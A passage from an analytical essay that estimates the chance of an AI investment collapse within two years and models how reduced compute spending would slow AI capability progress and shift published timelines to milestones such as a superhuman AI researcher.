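Other comparisons with the dot-com years have found less resemblance. *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (Chelikavada and Bennett, 2025) compared scientific citation networks with market data for 1994–2001 and 2017–2024. Patterns from the internet boom did not predict those of the AI boom, and Chelikavada and Bennett concluded that AI was either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble at all. Their data end before most of the present spending, so the result is mainly a reason not to rely on one precedent.

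### Surveys, official warnings and market prices

In Bank of America's survey of fund managers, the share who thought AI stocks were in a bubble rose from 41% in September 2025 to 54% in October. These figures are percentages of respondents rather than probabilities, and the question had no deadline. Chip stocks kept rising for another eight months. Owen Lamont, an economist who had previously argued that there was no AI bubble, has since put the chance that American stocks are in a bubble at 70%, according to 中财网. Applying the same two multiplications to his figure gives about 18%.

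Central banks have been no more specific about dates. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that "the risk of a sharp market correction has increased", according to Ball's *when the bubble bursts*. Goldman Sachs argued in a report published the same day that the market was not yet in a bubble, according to Landoni and Wang. A central bank has to prepare for unlikely disasters, so it may reasonably warn about a risk of 10%. Grantham's firm GMO (2026) expects AI to go through over-investment and then decline, as railways, electricity, radio and the internet did, but it also does not say when.

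Spending forecasts have the opposite weakness. Wang and Chen report that Goldman Sachs' baseline has yearly AI capex growing from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16% a year. A baseline describes what happens if things go roughly to plan, so the absence of a collapse in it is not evidence that a collapse is unlikely.

Option prices do have dates attached. An option that pays out if shares fall costs more when traders expect larger swings, so its price implies a volatility, σ. If prices moved at random with no drift, the chance of touching a level 40% below today's price within T years would be about

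2Φ(ln 0.6 ÷ (σ√T)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over two years, a volatility of 25%, reasonable for a broad technology index, gives 15%. A volatility of 40%, more typical of chipmakers, gives 37%. The first figure is very close to the crash rate of ordinary periods and the second is below the rate for run-ups.

The comparison is only rough. Investors overpay for protection against crashes, which makes option-implied odds too high. But Greenwood and colleagues count a 40% fall from any later high, not just from the starting price, so their definition includes more crashes.

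Low probabilities from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, need to be corrected downward. Someone who is sure that an event won't happen can sell a $1 contract on it for 5 cents, but has to tie up 95 cents for perhaps two years to earn those 5. That return is under 3% a year, often less than a government bond pays, so the price can stay at 5 cents even if the true chance is close to zero. Forecasting platforms that don't use money avoid this problem but give people less reason to update old forecasts.

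On either kind of site, the wording of the question matters more than the odds. A question about Nvidia's share price is tempting to ask because it is easy to settle, but its answer is an estimate of c. To get the probability of a funding collapse, a forecaster must multiply that estimate by the chance that investment would then fall too.

### Whether AI is exempt

Some people think these base rates don't apply to AI because its backers are so rich. The argument has merit. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of about −$26 billion, on capex of about $210 billion, so cash from their operations covered roughly seven eighths of their capex. Without new loans or share sales, they could have kept going by cutting capex by about an eighth, far short of 30%, though they would have had nothing left for dividends.

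Big tech companies' operating cash gives AI spending some protection against a loss of outside funding, but that protection is shrinking. If they spend a trillion dollars in 2027 and their operating cash stays at the third-quarter rate, losing outside money would force them to cut spending by about 26%. Some of that cash also comes from AI labs that depend on investors themselves, so it would fall when outside funding did. Landoni and Wang put planned capex for 2026 at 62% of the previous year's revenue at Microsoft and 65–72% at Meta, and note that established, highly profitable firms have rarely invested so intensively in a new technology. Companies may also stop funding a technology they can afford, as General Motors did with its robotaxis. Rich backers are a good reason to put i at 50% or lower, but not near zero.

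Landoni and Wang add that shortages of electricity, equipment and building land may prevent companies from building too much. If supply always lags behind demand, new capacity won't sit idle as fibre did in 2001, and a backlog of delayed projects would keep spending up for a while after investors lost interest. But a shortage severe enough to limit overbuilding could also reduce capex directly, so physical limits lower one input to the estimate and raise another.

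State support is a weaker argument against a collapse. Governments that see AI as a matter of national security might well rescue a leading lab. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested federal guarantees for AI infrastructure loans, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout, though he could change his mind in a crisis. Even so, replacing 30% of $765 billion would take about $230 billion a year, whereas the CHIPS Act of 2022, a major piece of American industrial policy, provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories over several years. A government could fail to prevent a funding collapse but still keep one or two labs supplied with compute, which might matter most for a timeline.

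The last argument is that transformative AI will arrive first and earn so much that investors never leave. This could easily happen if transformative AI comes soon. Suppose that each year a collapse has a 13% chance of happening and transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving, and that neither affects the other. The chance of a collapse within two years, before transformative AI arrives, is then about 18%, compared with 24% if transformative AI were impossible.

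The argument assumes that very capable AI would make its investors rich, but a technology can improve rapidly while competition ruins the companies behind it, as happened with solar panels. Someone who plans to combine the probability of a collapse with an AI timeline should also leave this adjustment out to avoid double counting, because the timeline already includes the chance that transformative AI comes first.

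### A defensible range

A reasonable forecaster could put the chance of an AI funding collapse over the next two years between 10% and 35%, an average hazard of 5–19% a year. The low end assumes a 30% chance of a crash, a 25% chance that investment falls within the period if there is a crash, and a 4% chance that it falls if there isn't. The high end assumes 60%, 55% and 5% for the same three probabilities.

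An estimate below 10% is reasonable only if the large technology firms would keep spending through almost any crash. An estimate much above 35% is reasonable only if a crash is likely and those firms would then cut spending sharply and soon, and the delays after past crashes are evidence against such a cut. Most of the risk falls in 2028 because so much of the spending for 2027 is already under contract. The firms' capex plans for 2028 will therefore be better evidence than their share prices. If several of them plan to spend less than in 2027, the top of the range will be too low.

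## From less money to less compute to slower progress

A funding collapse would cut purchases of new chips, but the chips companies already own would keep running. How much AI progress would slow depends on how fast the stock of chips still grew, how much of that stock went to research, and how closely research depends on computing power.

### How the stock of chips would grow

If chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, which is You's finding, a year's purchases of 100 units of computing power bring the total stock to about 167 units. Suppose that spending on new chips then halves and stays there, while computing power per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year. Buyers would add 70 units the next year, 98 the year after and 137 in the third year, bringing the stock to 472 units.

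The stock therefore still grows about 1.4-fold a year. But on the old trend it would have passed 472 units after only 1.1 years and reached 2,604 after three. The table shows the same calculation for other changes in spending, ignoring retired chips.

| Spending on new chips | Stock after three years | Time the old trend would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 2,604 units | 3.0 years |
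| Levels off | 777 units | 1.7 years |
| Falls 30% and stays there | 594 units | 1.4 years |
| Falls 50% and stays there | 472 units | 1.1 years |
| Falls 78% and stays there, as far as British railway investment fell | 301 units | 0.6 years |

Most of the loss occurs because spending stops growing. If spending levels off, the industry misses 1.3 of the three years of growth, and if spending halves, it misses only about half a year more. A plateau in spending should therefore worry forecasters nearly as much as a funding collapse, and it is probably more likely.

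The 1.4-fold rate is slightly cautious. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023 after inflation (90% interval 36–66%), or 45% a year before adjusting for inflation. At 45%, three years of halved spending would be worth 1.2 years of the old trend, with a range of 1.1 to 1.4 years across the interval. But the improvement comes in spurts. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. A slump would therefore do less harm if it began just before a new generation of chips than if it began just after.

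Chipmakers could also cut their prices. If a slump halved the price of Nvidia's chips, half the spending would buy as many as before, and the total stock of chips would grow as fast as it does when spending levels off. This is plausible, because Nvidia would still earn a gross margin of 50%, down from about 75%. But it would have less money to design the next generation, so chips might improve more slowly in later years.

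### Orders, half-built sites and old chips

Chip purchases would not fall as soon as investors lost interest, because lenders have already committed money for many of them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and should have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom, which guarantees most of the debt, could take over the lease or have the equipment sold, so somebody would probably use the chips in either case.

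Developers raised another $15.2 billion for five data centers for Anthropic before building began. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs' compute. That is persuasive for equipment already on order, but less so for the next round of orders. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the chip debt, which Broadcom guarantees, and 8.5% on the unguaranteed part. The unguaranteed part is also repaid last, which explains some of the gap. After a crash, suppliers would have good reason to stop offering such guarantees.

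Many chips are also always waiting to be installed. The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of only 12–16 million H100s was running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. If sales had stopped then, running compute would still have grown by between a quarter and two thirds over the next few months.

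Capital expenditure can fall without any fall in chip purchases, because some of it pays for future capacity, such as data center leases and power contracts, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If a company that puts 35% of its spending into buildings, as Alphabet does with its technical infrastructure spending, stopped all new construction, the cut would exceed the 30% threshold for a funding collapse. The company could still buy as many chips as the year before and install them in nearly finished sites, but it would run out of room a year or two later. Compute would then respond even later than we would expect from the spending figures.

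Retired chips matter little while the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves them out because the last two years of shipments make up most of the total (84% if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year). After a collapse, older chips would make up much more of the stock, so their lifespan would matter. Three years of halved spending would still grow the stock as much as 1.1 years of the old trend if every chip lasts six years, but only as much as about 0.7 years if every chip lasts three.

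In a slump, owners would probably keep chips in use for more than three years, because fewer new ones would be on sale.

### Cheap compute after a collapse

If some AI companies went bankrupt, survivors with plenty of cash could buy or rent their chips "at cents on the dollar", according to Transformer, and might even speed up their own research. But a crash would probably still delay very capable AI overall, according to the same article, if it scared off the larger pool of ordinary investors.

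Buying a rival's chips raises a lab's compute only once. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had compute equal to roughly 1.7 million H100s, and Anthropic had at least 1 million. If Anthropic had taken over everything OpenAI used, its compute would have grown up to 2.7-fold. That equals about 13 months of growth at the industry's rate, or less than nine months at the fourfold annual rate Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. The buyer would gain a useful lead over its competitors, then face the same slow growth in the total stock of compute as everyone else.

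Leading labs could bid for plenty of compute besides each other's. The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller AI companies, image and video generators, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's supply. If they doubled that share during three years of halved spending, their compute would grow 5.7-fold, much faster than the total stock, compared with 64-fold if it had continued to quadruple every year.

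Whether compute became cheap would depend on why investors left. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to supply tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process) is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. If customers still wanted that much AI after a stock market crash, they would quickly take up any spare chips, and prices might barely fall. Very cheap compute would suggest that demand for AI had dropped too, and few labs would then have the revenue to take advantage of it.

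Compute has already moved between labs without a bankruptcy. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100s' worth of chips, and part of a second site. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year, which may be well above the usual price. The deal suggests that chips would stay in use if their owner lost interest in them, but it happened during a shortage, so it is weak evidence of what prices would be in a slump.

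### Customers or research

Labs use the same chips to serve customers, study new methods and train new models, so they can move compute between these uses quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading lab that puts half of its compute into making its AI more capable, 5% into safety research and the remaining 45% into serving customers. These shares are assumed rather than measured, but they help show what could happen if investors stopped covering the lab's losses.

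Serving customers earns money now, while research earns it later, if at all. A lab that needed cash could cut research from 50% to 25% of its compute and use the freed chips to serve more customers. If the stock of chips then grew 2.8-fold over three years, research compute would grow only 1.4-fold. Growth of that size would have taken less than five months on the old trend. How labs divide their chips could therefore matter as much as the fall in chip purchases.

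Competition, however, discourages labs from cutting research. OpenAI's recent troubles with GPT-6.2 show how soon customers notice when a rival's model is better, and a lab that cut its research in half could lose the revenue it was trying to protect. But if all the labs ran short of money at once, each could cut research with less fear of falling behind. Even then, Google could keep spending from the profits of its other businesses, which would put pressure on labs that could not.

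A cut in research compute might also go unnoticed for a while. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses an estimate for OpenAI in which final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute and most of the rest goes to experiments. On that estimate, a lab that halved its research compute but protected its next training run would have to cut everything else by 56%. Its next model would arrive on time, but the missing experiments would hurt later models.

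### Why progress might slow in proportion to compute

That paper, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, has the clearest model of how slower growth in compute affects what AI can do. It measures ability by time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR, a research group that tests AI models, devised the measure for software tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months.

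The model uses four quantities: the time horizon Y, the compute C used to train a model, the compute E used for experiments, and the quality of the algorithms A. Multiplying A by C gives effective compute, and the time horizon depends on that alone:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve faster when labs run more experiments, but good ideas may get harder to find as the algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

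rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so after a while

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E.

If ideas quickly get harder to find, β is large and a given growth in experiments produces less algorithmic progress. If experiments stop growing, algorithms still improve, but ever more slowly.

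The last step puts the two parts together. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments remain fixed shares of total research compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute.

Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies γ was constant over that period. If γ stays constant, the two growth rates will stay proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take 0.95 for λ ÷ β from other work on OpenAI. With these values, a tenfold increase in training compute alone raises the time horizon nearly threefold. If the compute used for experiments also grows tenfold, the resulting improvements in algorithms bring the total increase to nearly eightfold.

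In the example of halved spending, the stock's growth falls from 2.5-fold to about 1.4-fold a year. Because growth compounds, the ratio of the new rate to the old is ln 1.41 ÷ ln 2.5, or 0.38. If research compute slowed as much as the stock, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would take about 18 months to double. For a lab whose compute growth fell from 4-fold to 1.4-fold a year, the ratio would be 0.25 and the doubling time about 28 months.

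Progress would probably be faster during the first year of a slump than the formula predicts, because the slowdown would take time to appear. Algorithmic progress takes some months to adjust to a change in the growth of experiments, and longer when compute is growing slowly. Labs also need time to install chips and train models on them.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing AI models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes built with nearly the same algorithms. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

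It roughly does. Across 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single shared slope explains 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark. The lines flatten a little at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest models to benefit fully from their size. Correcting for this raises the share to 95%.

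The result supports a forecast less strongly than the high percentages suggest. It comes from only two families of models, and the researchers estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured Llama's time horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. More importantly, the test covers only the effect of training compute, not whether algorithmic progress slows when experiments slow, an effect that accounts for nearly half of the predicted slowdown.

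Some flattening also remained after the correction. A curve that allows γ to fall as compute grows fits slightly better, explaining 97% of the variation. If γ does fall, each further doubling of the time horizon needs more compute than the last, so a slowdown in compute growth delays progress more. This small bend in a line fitted to 30 points would raise the forecast delay for tasks that take a person a week from two years to seven.

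### The forecast delays and METR's newer trend

In the paper's forecast, slower compute growth delays month-long tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The scenario involves no collapse, since OpenAI's compute keeps growing at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require happens after the slowdown. Suppose the pace of progress halves two years from now. A milestone four years away on the old trend would then have two years of progress left. That progress would take four years at the new pace, so the milestone would arrive two years late. A milestone eight years away would have six years of progress left and would arrive six years late. A slump in 2027 would affect more of the path than the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues studied, but it might be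 temporary.

Newer measurements show a faster trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period (about 3.6-fold growth a year), close to the seven months in the model, but only 130.8 days since 2023 (about sevenfold a year). *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, says the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The best model at the start of the year managed about five hours, and within a month or so the researcher already felt that their own forecasts were "much too conservative".

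This fits poorly with the idea that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so its growth did not speed up as much as the growth in time horizons did. *METR time horizons now 10x year* offers an explanation that would partly reconcile the model with these figures. It predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable part of labs' compute. On this view, labs got a temporary boost by moving compute into a kind of training they had previously neglected, and a slump would not prevent them from finding another such boost.

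The measurements are also getting less precise. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to measure the original trend took people eight hours or less, and the latest models fail few tasks even in the newer set. When a model passes almost every task, we can't tell from its score whether its time horizon is 30 hours or 100.

If the faster trend is right, a slump would cause a shorter delay, because less progress remains before any given milestone. Going from five hours to a working month takes about five doublings. If compute growth had slowed to 38% of its old rate at the start of 2026, those doublings would have taken about three years longer on the faster trend and nearly five years longer on the slower one.

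### Could AI researchers replace compute growth?

The main objection to this argument is that AI may soon do most AI research. If millions of AI systems can find better algorithms, progress might continue or even accelerate while the stock of chips barely grows. The extreme version of this is called a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity from the start, so their forecasts aren't evidence against one.

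An appendix to their paper adds researchers to the model and gives them about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress, leaving one third for experiments. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%, so hiring makes little difference.

By the same equation, total research labour, human and AI, would have to grow about fivefold a year to cancel out a fall in compute growth from 2.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year. Over three years that is a 140-fold increase. No company could hire that many people, but copying an AI researcher is much easier than hiring a human one.

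Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so it must slow down soon. The figure measures agent activity, valued at list prices, and a thousand times as much activity may be worth far less than a thousand times as many good researchers.

AI agents that do research also need chips. Over the past year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If agent capacity kept outgrowing raw capacity by the same ratio in a slump, it would grow about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate needed. Labs could make up the difference by giving agents a larger share of their chips, but that would leave fewer for experiments and customers. Better models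 could also get more research out of each chip, which is the most plausible way for automation to make up for lost compute.

Gan builds this feedback into a model based on a scenario from the AI Futures Project. The scenario begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months if compute doubles every six months. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of the compute a lab devotes to it, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The AI also gets better at research, and by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast.

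In these equations, a slump delays progress much less than a proportional slowdown would. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year from the start, the 18 months would become 26. If the lab also halved the share of compute it gave to research, they would become about 35. If progress slowed in strict proportion to the growth of compute, the same period would last six years.

Gan assumed the square root and the tenfold gain, so the calculation shows what automated research could do if it works that well. Anthropic warned investors in November about AI-driven progress, which makes the scenario's starting point look close. But the warning was about future models and did not cover how they would perform if compute stopped growing.

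Anthropic's spending suggests that compute still matters a great deal to it. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic paid a premium for compute at short notice that quarter, which a lab that could replace chips with better software would have less need to do. This is weak evidence, because much of the compute served customers, and a lab with excellent AI researchers would want more chips for them to use.

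Even the AI Futures Project, with its 2027 forecast, uses a model in which slower compute growth delays the milestones, although the model also includes AI speeding up research. So the disagreement is mostly about how much automation would shorten the delay caused by a slump.

How much a funding collapse would slow progress could depend largely on whether it came before or after AI could do most research. If it came before, the lost compute would matter about as much as Whitfill and colleagues predict, and progress at the leading labs might fall to a quarter of its old pace. If it came after, progress might fall only to about 70% of its old pace, as in the 26-month case. AI labs have probably already contracted for most of their 2027 compute, so someone who expects automated research by the end of that year should lean towards the 70% figure.

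## Adding a funding collapse to a timelines forecast

A funding collapse can delay an AI milestone only if it happens first. To add one to a timeline, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the collapse is to come before the milestone and how long the delay would be.

### The race, year by year

Suppose a forecaster assigns a hazard of 20% a year to a milestone such as a superhuman AI researcher. A funding collapse has a hazard of 13% a year, which matches the earlier estimate of about 25% over two years. After a collapse, AI progresses at 38% of its old pace, as it might if spending on chips halved, so the milestone's hazard drops to 7.6% a year. For now, the example assumes that the pace never recovers.

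Imagine 100 possible futures that begin today. In the first year, 20 of them reach the milestone. Of the other 80, 13% (10.4) have a collapse by the end of the year and 69.6 carry on as before. In the second year the milestone arrives in 20% of the 69.6 and in 7.6% of the 10.4, so 34.7 futures have now reached it. If m is the milestone's hazard, h is the collapse's hazard and s is the milestone's hazard after a collapse, the rules for each new year are:

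waiting, no collapse = (last year's waiting, no collapse) × (1 − m) × (1 − h)

waiting after a collapse = (last year's waiting after a collapse) × (1 − s) + (last year's waiting, no collapse) × (1 − m) × h

The table shows the results of these rules over ten years. In its last column, the milestone's hazard returns to 20% three years after a collapse, and no second collapse occurs.

| End of year | Waiting, no collapse | Waiting after a collapse | Reached | Reached if no collapse were possible | Reached if funding recovers after three years |
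|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 48% | 17% | 35% | 36% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 21% | 46% | 49% | 46% |
| 4 | 23% | 23% | 54% | 59% | 54% |
| 5 | 16% | 23% | 60% | 67% | 61% |
| 6 | 11% | 23% | 65% | 74% | 68% |
| 7 | 8% | 23% | 69% | 79% | 73% |
| 8 | 6% | 22% | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| 9 | 4% | 21% | 76% | 87% | 82% |
| 10 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 89% | 85% |

The risk of a collapse lowers the chance of reaching the milestone within five years from 67% to 60%, and doubles the chance of waiting more than ten years, from 11% to 22%. The median wait barely changes, from 3.1 years to 3.5, but the average wait rises from 5 years to 7.8.

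The median moves so little because the milestone comes before any collapse in about two thirds of the futures, so a collapse can't delay it. In the other third, the delay is long. Reporting only the median therefore makes a collapse look almost harmless.

If the recovery comes after three years, most of the long waits disappear. The chance of waiting more than ten years is then 15%, and the average wait is 5.6 years. Three years may be optimistic, since investment took three to five years just to stop falling after the four infrastructure collapses in British railways, American railroads and telecoms. However, progress could speed up again once spending starts growing, long before spending regains its peak.

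The results depend about equally on the collapse hazard and on how much a collapse slows progress. With no recovery, the chance of reaching the milestone within ten years is 84% if the hazard is 5% a year instead of 13%, and 74% if it is 19%. If AI already does most of the research and a collapse slows progress only to 70% of its old pace, the ten-year chance is 85%. If progress falls to a quarter of its old pace, the chance is 74%.

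### Slower and faster baselines

A forecaster who thinks the milestone is further away should worry more about a collapse, because there is more time for one to happen first. The next table repeats the calculation for a milestone with a hazard of 5% a year, which drops to 1.9% after a collapse.

| | No collapse possible | Collapse, no recovery | Collapse, recovery after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
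| Reached within 5 years | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Reached within 10 years | 40% | 31% | 36% |
| Reached within 15 years | 54% | 39% | 50% |
| Reached within 20 years | 64% | 45% | 61% |
| Median wait | 13.5 years | About 25 years | 15.1 years |

With this baseline, the collapse comes first 71% of the time. If funding never recovered, the median would move by more than a decade, but a slump lasting decades is hard to believe. A three-year slump moves the median by only 1.6 years. People with long timelines should therefore put more effort into estimating how long a slump would last than whether one will happen.

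For someone with a very short timeline, adding a funding collapse hardly changes the forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Suppose the chance is 50% in each year from 2027 to 2029, if the milestone hasn't already been reached. The risk of a collapse is perhaps 5% in 2027 and 21% in 2028. Including it lowers the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 from 75% to 74%, and by the end of 2029 from 88% to 85%. Mowshowitz also warns against plans that fail if the crucial events happen after 2027, and a collapse is one of the things that would delay them.

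Constant hazards keep the arithmetic simple, but few people's timelines have that shape. A forecaster can adjust a timeline of any shape by drawing a milestone date from it at random and then drawing a date for the collapse. The milestone date stays the same unless the collapse comes first, in which case the remaining wait gets longer. For example, with a milestone four years away and a collapse after two, the last two years of progress take 5.3 years at 38% of the old pace, so the milestone arrives after 7.3 years. If the old pace returns after three years of slump, the milestone arrives after 5.9 years. Repeating the draws and adjustment a few thousand times gives the new timeline.

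The 38% depends on the baseline, because it compares growth in compute after a collapse with 2.5-fold growth a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031 even without a collapse, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. If growth had already slowed to 1.6-fold a year and a collapse then cut it to 1.4-fold, progress would continue at about 70% of its previous pace. A late collapse might therefore slow progress less than an early one.

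### Why the cause of a collapse matters

So far the calculation has assumed that a collapse provides no evidence about AI itself. That would be reasonable if investors left because interest rates had risen. But if they left because AI had stopped improving or because customers found it useless, their departure would also be evidence that the milestone was further away than people had thought.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, where the milestone's hazard is 30% a year, or a slow path, where it is 10%. The average is still 20%. The hazard of a collapse caused by financial trouble is 5% a year on either path. The hazard of a collapse caused by disappointment with AI is 3% on the fast path and 13% on the slow path. The total hazard of collapse still averages 13%. If a collapse happened tomorrow, the right update would depend on its cause.

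| Cause of the collapse | Chance that AI is on the slow path | Milestone's hazard with normal funding | Milestone's hazard during the slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial trouble | 50% | 20% | 7.6% |
| Unknown | 69% | 16% | 6.1% |
| Disappointing AI | 81% | 14% | 5.2% |

During the slump, the lack of money matters more to the forecast than what the collapse reveals about AI. Once funding recovers, only that evidence still matters. A forecaster who had seen a purely financial collapse could then go back to 20%, but one who had seen AI disappoint its customers should stay near 14%.

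Before any collapse has happened, this correlation makes almost no difference to the forecast. In the same example without recovery, the chance of reaching the milestone within five years is 57% with the correlation and 56% if collapses are equally likely on both paths. The ten-year chance is 71% either way. The correlation makes collapses more common on the slow path, where the milestone was probably distant anyway, and less common on the fast path, and these effects nearly cancel. A forecaster can therefore leave the correlation out of today's timeline, but would need to include it once a collapse happens.

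Ruchir Sharma's warning about the bond market describes a funding collapse with a financial cause. He thinks the technology is valuable, and 虎嗅网 reports that he expects a few survivors among some 70,000 AI startups to keep advancing it after a crash. *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?* (Pretentious Penguin, 2026), a short question posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, describes a more extreme case. Share prices had fallen just as AI was producing striking results in mathematics, and the post raises the possibility that superintelligence was one to five years away if investment continued, but that nobody would pay for the compute. If that happened, the forecaster should lower the milestone's hazard to account for the missing compute, but should not also change their estimate of how hard the milestone is.

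Revenue can help distinguish the causes of a funding collapse. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he would treat at least fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for longer ones. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly twelvefold in a year, well above the higher threshold, although OpenAI's had stalled by the autumn. If investment collapsed while revenue was still growing that fast, disappointment would be an unlikely cause.

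This test works best at the start of a slump. Some of the labs' customers are startups funded by venture capital, and they would buy less AI once they lost that funding, however good the AI was. Capability tests of new models would then be better evidence, as long as forecasters allow for the labs having had less compute to train them. Neither adjustment would be needed if the collapse came only from cheaper chips.

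### How published forecasts treat investment

Most published timelines allow for slower growth in compute, but their central forecasts do not include a fall in spending. The November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project relies mainly on trends in AI's contribution to research. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The update's simple methods extend such trends and give dates for a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. None has a separate term for investment, so each implicitly assumes continued funding.

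The group's full model does include compute, but as a path the group set in advance. In the 2025 version, the group acknowledged that growth could slow as companies reached limits on chips, investment, recruitment and energy. That version's forecast was later than the group's previous one, and lower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year of the delay. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) likewise expected slower growth in training compute and staff to slow progress, before counting any help from AI.

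Whether a forecast already accounts for a funding collapse depends on what it assumes. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said its forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible. Read literally, that excludes a collapse, because labs that can't pay for chips are not moving as fast as technology allows. The November forecasts exclude only deliberate slowdowns, but their simple methods don't model a collapse, so a reader still has to add one.

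METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, simplifies the AI Futures Project's model from 33 parameters to 8. In the simpler model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and annual growth then declines from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is in 2032. At 2.6-fold a year, compute would grow almost 18-fold in three years, compared with less than threefold in a slump with 1.4-fold annual growth.

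Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. His example of a wall is slower growth in compute and staff combined with a lack of new ideas. A funding collapse would slow the growth in compute and staff, so anyone who gives 2036 as a limit should also give the chance of a collapse.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that the trends in compute, investment, data and energy can feasibly continue to 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why they might not. Growth that is feasible may still be unlikely, so this conclusion doesn't rule out a funding collapse. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI forecasts a gradual slowdown in which investors move cautiously without pulling out, and the first trillion-dollar computing cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030.

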